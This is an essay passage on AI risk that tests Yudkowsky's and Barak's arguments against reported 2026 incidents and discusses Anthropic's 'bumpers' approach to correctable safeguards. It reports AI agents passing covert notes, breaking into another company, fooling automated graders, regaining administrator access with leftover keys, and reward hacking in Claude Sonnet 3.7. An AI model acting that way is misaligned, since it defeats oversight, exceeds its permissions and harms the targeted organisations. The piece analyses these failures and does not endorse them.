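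Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) instead proposes that developers of early human-level AI make it a top priority to build and test safeguards that let them correct a misaligned model after they have built or even deployed it. It compares these safeguards to the barriers that keep a child's badly aimed bowling ball out of the gutter. The safeguards reduce the need to align the model correctly on the first try, as long as they keep working when a capable model tries to defeat them. Safeguards can also fail without any opposition, as when Viking 1 lost its means of repair.

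An AI's own foresight prevents accidents, but it doesn't stop an agent that is willing to do harm, as Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident showed.

People don't always act on foresight either. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had calculated, before the Chernobyl disaster, how its reactor design could explode. Officials considered the fix too expensive and relied on written rules instead, but the control room didn't display the value operators needed to follow them.

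### The test of 2026

The incidents of 2026 give both sides some evidence. Barak predicted visible failures that would grow in size before a catastrophe, and OpenAI's agents went from passing notes in May to breaking into another company in July. OpenAI also found that when agents tried to fool automated graders, they were highly explicit about it in their written reasoning.

Everyone survived these failures and could learn from them, and the companies made repairs. By July 23, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models involved, and on July 25 it stopped training the main model. It also began putting several independent barriers around high-risk tests, so that a single flaw would no longer be enough to cause a failure. The first premise describes this ordinary cycle of failure and correction.

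Yudkowsky can point out that the cycle ran slowly. An internal team saw some of the agents' activity around May 26, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Its first repairs didn't last either. On July 19, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the server's storage and used them to regain administrator access.

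Anthropic had a similar experience. It didn't notice reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7 until late in training, and afterward it built tools to detect the behavior. But by spring 2026, the company was producing new training environments faster than those tools and its reviewers could check them.

The incidents can't settle the fourth premise. The agents were trying to get test answers, and nothing suggests that any of them could have taken over the world or was waiting for a chance to. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) notes that the book's argument concerns a hypothetical superintelligence, not existing systems. Repairs that contain today's agents have not yet been tested on one capable of taking over the world.

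The incidents are relevant to whether people correct mistakes faster than the danger grows. In the two weeks between OpenAI's June alert and the intrusion, a model updated every five hours would have received 67 updates.
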